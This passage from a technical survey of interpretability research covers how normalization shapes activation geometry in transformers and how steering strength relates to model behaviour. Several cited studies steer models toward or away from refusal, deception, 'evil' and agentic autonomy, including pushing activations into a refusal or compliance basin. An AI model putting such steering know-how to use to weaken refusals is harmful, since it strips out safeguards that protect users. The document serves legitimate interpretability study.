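where F is the attention or feedforward block. The size of F's output depends on the angle of x but not on its length, so the same output turns a long activation less than a short one. Suppose a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the activation. An activation of norm 10 turns by 45 degrees, and one of norm 100 turns by 5.7 degrees. After the next normalization, the new content has a cosine of 0.71 with the first activation and 0.10 with the second.

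Multiplying an activation by 10 has the same effect on its direction after the next block as dividing that block's output by 10. Scaling earlier in the model weakens the influence of more blocks. It has no effect just before the final normalization, because no later block adds to the activation.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, apply this reasoning to whole models. Before training, all blocks write outputs of about the same expected length. The residual stream gets longer as these outputs accumulate, so later blocks change its direction less. Training could compensate by enlarging the later blocks' weights, but weight decay discourages this. Using ten mathematics problems, they measured the length of each layer's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, dropped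 sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

### Diminishing returns from an added direction

The same geometry limits what researchers can achieve by adding a direction to an activation. Let the activation have norm n and cosine c with the direction, and let the added vector have length an, so that a is the added length as a multiple of the original norm. The projection rises from nc to n(c + a). The square of the new norm is

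n² + 2(nc)(an) + (an)² = n²(1 + 2ac + a²).

Dividing the new projection by the new norm gives the new cosine:

(c + a) / √(1 + 2ac + a²).

| Added length a | Starting cosine −0.5 | Starting cosine 0 | Starting cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

When the cosine starts at 0, adding half the vector's original norm along the direction raises it by 0.45, while going from two norms to four raises it by only 0.08. When it starts at −0.5, it rises evenly at first and then levels off. The projection keeps growing linearly with a, so plotting it gives a straight line even though the normalized component that the next block receives levels off.

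Normalization also shrinks everything else in the activation. With c = 0 and a = 4, the original content enters the next block at 1/√17, or 24 percent, of its former strength. A large addition may therefore change behaviour by weakening other information as well as by strengthening the concept.

The formula describes only the input to the next block, and later blocks can amplify or counteract the change. It also does not describe how behaviour depends on the cosine; only steering experiments can measure that relationship.

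### How long activations are

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that norms grew with depth in all of them. The table shows the norms before normalization.

| Model | Mean norm | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 237 | 37 | 16% | 7,186 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 812 | 40 | 5% | 5,962 |
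| Pythia-1.4B | 78 | 13 | 17% | 1,374 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 216 | 25 | 11% | 3,119 |
| GPT-J 6B | 111 | 30 | 27% | 4,758 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 20 | 44% | 3,288 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 3 | 26% | 549 |

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without these norms. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an average activation produces a sum whose cosine with the added vector is 0.64 in Llama-3-8B and 0.01 in GPT-Neo. Because norms grow with depth, the same vector also changes the activation's angle less in a later layer than in an early one.

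The growth may occur because a block receives only the normalized activation, which doesn't include the stored vector's length. Without that length, the block can't easily subtract exactly the right amount to erase something, so writing new content at a larger size is easier. Erasure does seem to happen, though. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half wrote vectors pointing partly against the existing residual stream, while layers in the second half mostly reinforced it.

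The standard deviations appear to be averages within layers, since the growth of norms with depth would alone make them larger. If every norm in a layer were the same, projection and cosine would rank texts identically. In four of the seven models, the spread is small enough that the two rankings are usually similar. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, also reports that norms concentrate in a narrow range in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

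A few extreme tokens could explain the spread in Llama-2-7B's norms, which makes the model look like an exception. If one token in every 27,500 had the largest norm in the table and all other tokens had the same norm as each other, the standard deviation would be 20.

### A few entries that dominate the norm

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced such extreme norms to a handful of entries. They use "activation" for a single entry of the vector, and call it "massive" if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the two largest entries were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2.

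The massive entries appeared only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break, always in the same two positions in the vector. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Entries of 2,622 and 1,547 together give a norm of about 3,040. If the rest of the vector is as long as an average activation in this model, normalization shrinks it to 1.4 percent of the normalized vector's length.

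The massive entries are important to the model but carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69 to 37 percent. When they set the same entries to their average values, accuracy didn't change. The entries work like constants built into the model, so a large norm on these tokens doesn't mean that a concept is strongly present.

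These constants can still distort measurements of concepts. If a probe's direction has a weight of only 0.01 on the larger of the two positions, that entry adds 26 to the projection. An average over the tokens of a short text also mostly reflects these constants unless the researcher leaves out the affected tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how the massive entries arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, an early feedforward block writes them in proportion to the square of the normalized activation's projection onto one direction. Doubling that projection quadruples the output, so most tokens get almost nothing and a few get very large values. A late block removes the entries by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In the models they tested, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive entries when placed first in the text, so a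 token's position matters far more than its meaning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the early block's input controls whether the massive entries appear.

After normalization, all the affected tokens have almost the same activation, whatever their original content. Many attention heads attend to them by default. Making the entries even larger barely changes the normalized activation, as the saturation formula predicts. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay raised the largest entry from 3,818 to 12,275, but the model's predictions became slightly worse and fewer heads concentrated on these tokens.

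Models can be trained without massive entries. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained with a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and did not develop the usual outliers.

### Neurons that lower confidence by adding length

In one known case, a model uses vector length to control how confident its predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last feedforward block. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. These neurons have unusually large output weights, yet they do little to favour one token over another.

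When GPT-2 Small converts its final activation into a score for each token, about a dozen of the activation's 768 dimensions have almost no influence. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. This makes the vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

For example, suppose three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. If a neuron doubles the vector's length by writing at right angles to everything that affects the scores, normalization halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the words keep their order but the model's confidence in the first one falls.

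To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average, first with LayerNorm working normally and then with its scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed did not significantly change the effect on the model's predictions for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

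Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident errors. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small predicts each next token with very high confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Holding that neuron at or below its average value from the passage's first occurrence lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent.

The result complicates the idea that a longer vector means more confidence. Here, distance along certain directions encodes doubt, and increasing it lowers the normalized projections onto all the others. The effect still depends on angle, since lengthening the entire final activation would change nothing because normalization would cancel it. The entropy neurons work because they lengthen only the part that doesn't directly affect the scores.

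### Models without normalization

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tested whether GPT-2 Small can work without rescaling each activation separately. He replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, so that doubling an activation's deviation from its mean doubled what the block received. Replacing all of them at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing them one at a time, with further training in between, worked. The first token and the end-of-text marker initially needed their own constant because their norms were much larger, but later training made this unnecessary.

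The final model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 Small that had the same amount of extra training and kept its LayerNorm. On a broader collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about as much.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On web text, the gap from the best comparison model was between 0.01 and 0.07. The largest model failed badly on a few sequences from the broader collection, which raised its average loss there from 2.4 to 130. Its median loss stayed close to the original's.

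The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages no longer affected the loss. This supports Stolfo and colleagues' account, because when the scale is fixed, extra length in dimensions that don't directly affect the scores can't shrink the rest of the vector. Baroni and colleagues think that disabling these neurons only partly explains the overconfidence.

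These experiments show that GPT-2 can work without normalizing each activation separately, but they don't show that the rescaling has no effect in the original model. Researchers often estimate an attention head's effect on the correct token's score by treating the normalization scale as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates were off by an average of 49 percent of the true effect.

Norms also became more even in the new models. The first token's norm had reached about 3,600 in GPT-2 Medium, but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues had added a penalty for uneven norms, but they saw the same change without it. When all norms are similar, scaling every vector by the same fixed amount has nearly the same effect as normalization, so the models' success is weak evidence about whether length could carry information about a concept.

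Another replacement, DynamicTanh, applies tanh(αx) to each entry separately, where α is a learned number. It doesn't divide by the norm, so one large entry no longer shrinks the others. But each entry still saturates, with outputs of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.999 when αx is 1, 2 and 4. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DynamicTanh predicted text about as well as the standard model, and its largest entry was 153 instead of 3,818.

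### Normalization after or around a block

The argument so far assumes normalization before each block. As Ferrando and colleagues note, early transformers normalized afterwards:

new x = Norm(x + F(x)).

Normalizing the residual stream after every block returns it to a standard length, apart from the effect of the learned weights. Its norm can't be 10 in one place and 100 in another, so every block's output is added to a vector of similar length. BERT normalizes this way, which may be why the study of adjective scales got such similar results from dot products and cosines.

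The saturation formula still applies, but each rescaling now permanently shrinks what the vector already contained. Suppose ten blocks each add a vector as long as the starting activation and at right angles to everything before. With normalization before each block, the cosine between the starting and final activations is 1/√11, or 0.30. With normalization after each block, the cosine falls by a factor of √2 each time and ends at 0.03.

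A third design, sandwich normalization, normalizes both the input and the output of a block:

new x = x + Norm(F(Norm(x))).

Normalizing each block's output prevents any single block from adding an enormous vector. The residual stream can still grow, so later blocks still change its direction less. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, this normalization reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 520, with slightly better predictions. It also limits how a block can express degree. Apart from the effect of the learned weights, the block's output has the same length for every token, so the block can add a larger "hot" component only by making other components smaller.

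## How model behaviour responds to steering strength

Normalization limits how much of an added direction reaches the next block, but it takes an experiment to find out what the addition does to the model's behaviour. In additive steering, a researcher picks a layer and replaces each activation h there with

h + αv,

where v is a direction, usually a difference of means, and α is the steering coefficient. A negative α pushes the other way.

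To measure a dose-response curve, the researcher runs the same prompts at several values of the steering coefficient α, scores the outputs and plots the average score against α. The score may be the probability of a certain answer or a second language model's rating of the text. Strong steering can turn text into gibberish, so the researcher also needs to score fluency. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steer models towards emotions and personality traits and report the best score achieved while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85 percent. This is a fair way to compare steering methods, but one point per curve doesn't show how the score changes with α.

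### Why the simplest curve is an S

Suppose a model is completing "The weather today is", only "hot" and "mild" are possible, and the researcher steers just before the output. With λ for the activation and γ for the output vectors of words, the log-odds of "hot" against "mild" are

(λ + αv)·(γ(hot) − γ(mild)) = ℓ + sα.

Here ℓ is the log-odds without steering, and s is the dot product of v with γ(hot) − γ(mild). Each unit of α adds the same amount, s, to the log-odds. Converting log-odds to probabilities bends this straight line into an S. With ℓ = −3 and s = 1.5, the results are:

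| Coefficient | Log-odds of "hot" | Probability of "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% |

The same coefficient can change the probability of "hot" by very different amounts on two prompts. A coefficient of 2 raises the log-odds by 3 on both, but it raises the probability by 45 percentage points on the first prompt and by less than 5 on another that starts at log-odds of −6.

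This calculation leaves out the final normalization layer, and that layer makes the log-odds level off at large coefficients. If the intervention is at an earlier layer, the calculation also leaves out every layer between that one and the output.

### A theory with many tokens

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) extends the idea to a whole vocabulary. Its simplified model sorts all tokens into separate concepts, and a token is more probable after a context from its own concept than after any other. Each context has its own freely learned vector, which a matrix converts into token scores without any layers. The paper assumes that the trained model matches the probabilities in the data exactly. It steers with the difference between the mean vector of contexts that belong to the target concept and the mean vector of those that don't.

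Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. M is the token's average log-probability in the target contexts minus its average in the others. Suppose "table", "happy" and "ecstatic" start with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent and have M values of 0, 2 and 3.

| Coefficient | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
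|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% |

The combined probability of the two joy words follows an S-shaped curve, but the probability of "happy" falls after the coefficient passes 2 because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. The probability of the target concept always rises with α, following an S-shaped curve that may be stretched. The probability of most single tokens rises to a peak and then declines, and only tokens with the highest M keep rising. A researcher who tracks one word may therefore see its probability fall while the concept is still becoming more probable.

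The theory also describes how steering affects cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Near α = 0, cross-entropy grows with α² in both directions, so doubling a small coefficient quadruples the increase. In a real transformer, cross-entropy levels off at very large coefficients because, after normalization, the activation consists almost entirely of the steering direction and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

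Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts. At each coefficient, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. Cross-entropy behaved as predicted in every model. Most of the concept curves were S-shaped. The fits were worst for early layers and for difficult concepts such as lying.

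The judge caused one of the mismatches. As Gemma 3 1B was steered more strongly towards "evil", the share of outputs judged evil rose early, dipped, and rose again. The judge had counted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter instruction removed much of the early rise. Even with a perfect judge, a yes/no question measures only how often evil appears in the outputs, so the curve would look the same whether the evil texts were all mild or all extreme.

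### Steerability as a slope

If a question has two possible answers, researchers can avoid the S-shaped curve of probabilities by measuring log-odds. Braun (2025) did this for Llama 2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 questions and measured the average log-odds of the intended answer on 500 others at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. "Steerability" is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven averages.

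This slope corresponds to s in the weather example. Steering just before the output would give the same s for every question with the same two answer tokens, apart from normalization. At layer 13, where Braun steered, the effect varied a lot between questions, and some were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector made the intended answer less likely. The average effect can still be positive when some questions are anti-steerable. If the log-odds rise by 2 on 70 percent of questions and fall by 1 on the rest, the average rise is 1.1. Braun therefore also measures the share of anti-steerable questions. Behaviours whose training examples differed in similar directions had a smaller share of these questions and a larger average effect.

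Questions can also be anti-steerable because the steering vector favours certain answer tokens. A vector that partly favours "A" over "B" helps when "A" is the intended answer and hurts when "B" is. According to Braun, an earlier study of the same question sets traced some of the unreliability to such preferences, even though the training data were balanced.

### Curves that turn down or jump

The curves are more complicated when the outcome is free text. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, pirate speech and imitations of Marie Curie. They used coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, to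 near zero at large coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

Different scoring methods probably explain why trait scores fell even though the theory predicts that the target concept only becomes more probable. The judge in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, whereas GPT-4.1 rated whether the response showed the trait. A string of words for joy is therefore more likely to be accepted by the first judge than to be rated as joyful by GPT-4.1.

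*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports that the shape of the curve relating behaviour to steering strength depended on the trait. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as it worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help.

- **Autonomy** rose and then collapsed. A coefficient of 2 raised the number of actions other than asking for help from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario, and a coefficient of 3 had a similar effect. Above 5, the model took no actions at all.
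- **Eagerness to use tools** first got worse. At a coefficient of 2, the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38 to 58 percent. At 3, the model made 4.26 calls per scenario, compared with 1.34 without steering, and 88 percent of them were web searches.
- **Persistence and risk-taking** only suppressed behaviour. The model asked for help less often but did little else instead.

Yap calls the second pattern a phase transition, but the main experiment used only three coefficients, which is weak evidence for the shape of the response. The effect of a coefficient also depends on which tokens are steered. Steering for autonomy worked when Yap applied it at every token, but the same coefficients had no detectable effect when applied only to the tokens that the model generated.

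*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) compares steering with a standard way of inducing moods in psychology experiments, in which people write about a time when they felt grateful or had no control. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played 100 personas and answered questions on a seven-point scale. In some runs it wrote about such an event first, and in others Fan instead steered it by adding a direction taken from people's own texts.

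| Coefficient | Gratitude | Readable answers | Sense of control | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 100% | 4.25 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 3.97 | 100% | 3.14 | 97% |
| 2.5 | 4.55 | 100% | 2.92 | 93% |
| 3.2 | 5.72 | 97% | 2.86 | 91% |
| 3.9 | 6.19 | 72% | 2.39 | 77% |

Average gratitude and average sense of control both kept moving in the intended direction as the steering coefficient rose. Gratitude barely changed up to a coefficient of 1.8, while more than half of the drop in sense of control had happened by then. Writing about a grateful moment gave a gratitude score of 4.85, which steering matched at a coefficient of about 2.7. Writing about a lack of control gave a score of 3.90, and even the weakest steering had a stronger effect. At the highest coefficient, about a quarter of the runs had no readable answers even after retries, so the averages there leave out the runs that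 steering damaged most.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, how small a dose it needs, from its efficacy, how large its effect can become. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies this distinction to refusal steering vectors, which researchers usually calibrate in chat and then use in agents. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting and compared the midpoints, the coefficients that produce half of the full effect. For a vector that induces refusals, the midpoint fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent for Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 4.8 to 5.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The upper ends of the fitted curves hardly differed between the two settings.

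Comparing chat and agent settings at a single dose can therefore mislead. For the Qwen vector, the effect in the agent was 10 times the effect in chat at one dose and 0.84 times at another. The ratio crossed 1 in all five cases that Pinto analysed this way, so each vector could look stronger or weaker in agents than in chat, depending on the dose.

Response curves with matching upper ends don't establish equal efficacy, because the text may no longer be coherent at those doses. A collapse in the score can also distort the fitted midpoint. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's refusal score reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. The fitted midpoint was 37, in the range where the score was falling, and Pinto excluded this case.

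### Activation plateaus

Steering can also have step-like effects because of how a model's layers process the change. *Activation plateaus* reports that when researchers gradually move one input's activation towards another's, later layers barely respond for most of the way but change suddenly somewhere in the middle. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no regions of such weak response in untrained models, and the regions' boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

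According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), plateaus surround real activations but not random points from the same distribution. This suggests that models learn to correct small errors, such as interference from overlapping features. If so, a small push along a meaningless direction should change a model's output less than one along a feature the model uses.

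Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They turned layer 2 activations towards a concept such as gender or wealth, or towards a mixture of two concepts, and recorded the angle at which the response near the output crossed a threshold. Single concepts crossed it at a smaller angle than mixtures, as predicted, but the difference was small. They summarise the difference with an exponent, which was about 2.3 and would be 2 if there were no preference for single concepts. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions crosses the threshold at an angle whose sine is only about 5 percent larger than for either direction alone.

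Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe steering as moving an activation from one region, or basin, to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found separate basins for refusal and compliance. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. When they steered from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each activation so that it would land in the Chinese basin produced 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength. For these concepts, crossing a basin boundary seems to matter more than the distance moved.

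Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities can help identify what causes a step. If the curve bends only because of the conversion to probabilities, the log-odds form a straight line. With a plateau, they would stay flat and then jump. Plateaus also become more pronounced as more layers separate the intervention from the measurement. This may be why steering weekdays changed behaviour in steps at layer 2 and smoothly at layer 28. It may also explain some of the uneven jumps in the birth-year edits.

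### Coefficients relative to the norm

The size of the change to an activation is the coefficient times the length of v, so it equals the coefficient only when v has length one. Yap's vector for autonomy had a length of 10.6 and the one for deference had a length of 28.5, so a coefficient of 2 added a vector of length 21 for autonomy and 57 for deference.

The effect of a steering coefficient also depends on the activation's norm, so *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) converts its coefficients into fractions of the layer's mean norm. At layer 26, coefficients of 75 to 450 were 0.23 to 1.39 times this norm. The mean norm dropped from 410.8 at layer 27 to 285.2 at a later layer, so a coefficient of 300 would rise from 0.73 to 1.05 times the norm. Xenos and colleagues scale the added vector to each token's norm, which also adjusts for differences between tokens.

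The length of the steering vector relative to the activation varies widely between studies. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) cites a case where steering worked with a vector nearly ten times as long as the activation. In its own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the largest addition that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 percentage points of accuracy without steering was 1 percent of the activation's length.

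Even steering strengths given relative to the size of the activation need a clear definition. Yap reports that the strongest addition for tool use was 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If this means the root mean square of the activation's 2,048 entries, the added vector was only 0.28 times as long as the activation.

In Pinto's experiments, the midpoints for Gemma-3-12B were 2,320 in chat and 1,434 in the agent. This difference is about 70 times the difference for Qwen2.5-7B, but in both models the agent midpoint was about 62 percent of the chat midpoint. Scaling by the norm would not make the two settings equivalent, because Pinto found that differences in norm did not explain the shifts. A relative coefficient makes the sizes of two interventions comparable, but a model can still be more sensitive to one of them.

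### Graded outputs from a yes/no feature

A smooth dose-response curve is weak evidence that a model represents degrees of a concept, because steering can produce graded output even when the feature normally has only two values. Suppose natural texts produce activations at only two positions along the "hot" direction, corresponding to coefficients of 0 and 4 in the weather example. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 then move the activation to positions that no natural text produces, but the output layer still returns probabilities of 18, 50 and 82 percent.

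Averaging over prompts can also hide abrupt changes. If the model's answer switches from "mild" to "hot" at a different coefficient for each prompt, the average over hundreds of prompts rises smoothly.

The spread of individual scores can help detect this. In Fan's gratitude experiment, the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.0 without steering, 1.4 at a coefficient of 2.5, 1.3 at 3.2 and 0.9 at 3.9. If steering had made all the personas gradually more grateful at the same rate, the spread should have stayed near 1.0. A mixture of unaffected and fully shifted personas would give about 1.5 at a coefficient of 2.5 and 1.3 at 3.2, close to the actual values. But personas that respond gradually at different rates could produce a similar spread.

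Reading the outputs at intermediate coefficients would be more informative. If a direction encodes temperature, moderate steering should make the model describe warm days. If it encodes only whether the day is hot, the model should describe either mild days or hot ones, and the coefficient should change how often it describes each.

A large steering coefficient can also push the model towards particular tokens. At a coefficient of 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most probable next tokens for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. On a seven-point questionnaire, steering might favour the token "7", which would raise the average score even if nothing that represents mood had changed.

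In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) guarded against this when steering models that were choosing between two actions in strategic games. Before adding the payoff-incentive direction, they removed the component that distinguishes the answer letters. This prevents a direct push towards one letter, although later layers could still convert the rest of the direction into a preference for that letter.

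## Experiments that separate length from direction

Ordinary steering experiments can't show whether a model responds to an activation's direction or to its length, because adding a vector usually changes both, by amounts that depend on the angle between the vector and the activation. For example, adding a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 increases the activation's length to 17.3 if the cosine between them is 0.5, but leaves it at 10 if the cosine is −0.5.

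Several studies from 2026 therefore changed or removed one of the two and held the other fixed.

### Probes without the length

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests how much accuracy a linear probe loses without the norm. The experiment used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four two-class datasets: true and false answers (TruthfulQA), toxic and non-toxic comments (CivilComments), and positive and negative film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB). For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva trained one probe on the raw activations, one on activations scaled to length one, and one on the norm alone. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models, where guessing gives about 50 percent.

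| Dataset | Raw activation | Scaled to length one | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy using the length alone never exceeded 58 percent.

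This test is easy to pass for six of the models because scaling every activation to length one hardly changes their data. Three quarters of the way through their layers, the norm at the last prompt token had a standard deviation of only 6 to 9 percent of its mean. Gemma-2-9B is more informative because the same figure was 53 percent. Its probes were the least accurate among the seven models, but they also lost less than a percentage point of accuracy without the length, and predicting from the norm alone was no better than guessing.

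Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found almost the same thing for grammar in GPT-2. They trained some structural probes on the raw activations and others on the output of LayerNorm. These probes map words to points so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's syntax tree.

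A structural probe can reproduce most of LayerNorm's effect. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned vector g are the same linear operation for every token, and the added vector b cancels because the probe uses only differences between words. No fixed linear map can reproduce the division by each token's own standard deviation, so comparing probes on raw and normalized activations isolates the effect of length. The best probe recovered 77.55 percent of the links from raw activations and 77.41 percent from normalized ones. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest points in the network, where norms grow sharply.

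### A change of projection at fixed norm

These probe results leave open whether distance along a concept's direction carries information about degree, because the norm of the whole vector and its projection onto that direction are different quantities.

Suppose a model's activations for "mild", "hot" and "scorching" all have norm 10, with projections of 1, 4 and 7 onto a heat direction. The cosines are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the component perpendicular to the heat direction shrinks from 9.9 to 9.2 to 7.1 to keep the norm constant. The projection ranks the three words by heat, but a probe trained only on the norm can't distinguish them. Scaling the activations to length one removes no information a probe could use. When the norm is fixed, changing the projection changes the angle, so it can be true both that the concept is in the angle and that the projection encodes intensity. The probe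 results are evidence only against the idea that a model encodes these concepts in the length of the whole activation.

The datasets can't test graded intensity either, since each has only two classes for a probe to separate. The syntax probes come closer to a graded test because they learn to predict a count of links, but their score measures only whether they join the right pairs of words.

A direct test would need texts with human ratings of degree and a model whose norms vary as much as Gemma's. Researchers could then check whether the ratings follow the projection or the cosine more closely. In a model with nearly constant norms, the two are almost proportional, so the comparison would not distinguish them.

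### Steering with a chosen angle and norm

Aparin and Gaintseva also steered the seven models with methods that control the angle, the norm or both. They write an activation as

h = r(cv + √(1 − c²)u),

where r is its norm, v is the concept's direction, c is the cosine between them, and u is a vector of length one along the rest of the activation. For v they used a difference of means from 256 pairs of examples. They compared six methods:

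| Method | New activation | Norm | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | h + αv, same α for every token | changes | differs between tokens |
| Addition with rescaling | h + αv, scaled back to norm r | r | differs between tokens |
| Matched addition | h + αv, with α chosen for each token | changes | γ |
| Spherical steering | r(γv + √(1 − γ²)u) | r | γ |
| Fixed rotation | h turned towards v by a set angle | r | differs between tokens |
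| Scaled spherical steering | βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)u) | βr | γ |

Matched addition and spherical steering produce activations that have the same angle to v and differ only in length. Suppose an activation has norm 10 and cosine 0.1 with v, and the target cosine is 0.7. Matched addition adds 8.75 along v, which raises the norm to 13.9 and leaves the component perpendicular to v at 9.9. Spherical steering keeps the norm at 10 by shrinking the perpendicular component to 7.1.

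The two methods gave similar results at low target cosines, but at high ones spherical steering worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, much more. To confirm that length was responsible, Aparin and Gaintseva varied the multiplier β in scaled spherical steering. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered value (higher is worse) and the average percentage-point gain in the target behaviour, such as the share of positive continuations.

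| Target cosine | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 | Gain, β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20 percent longer nearly halved perplexity in every repetition. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls how stable the model remains. They describe increasing the norm modestly as a way to preserve fluency under strong steering.

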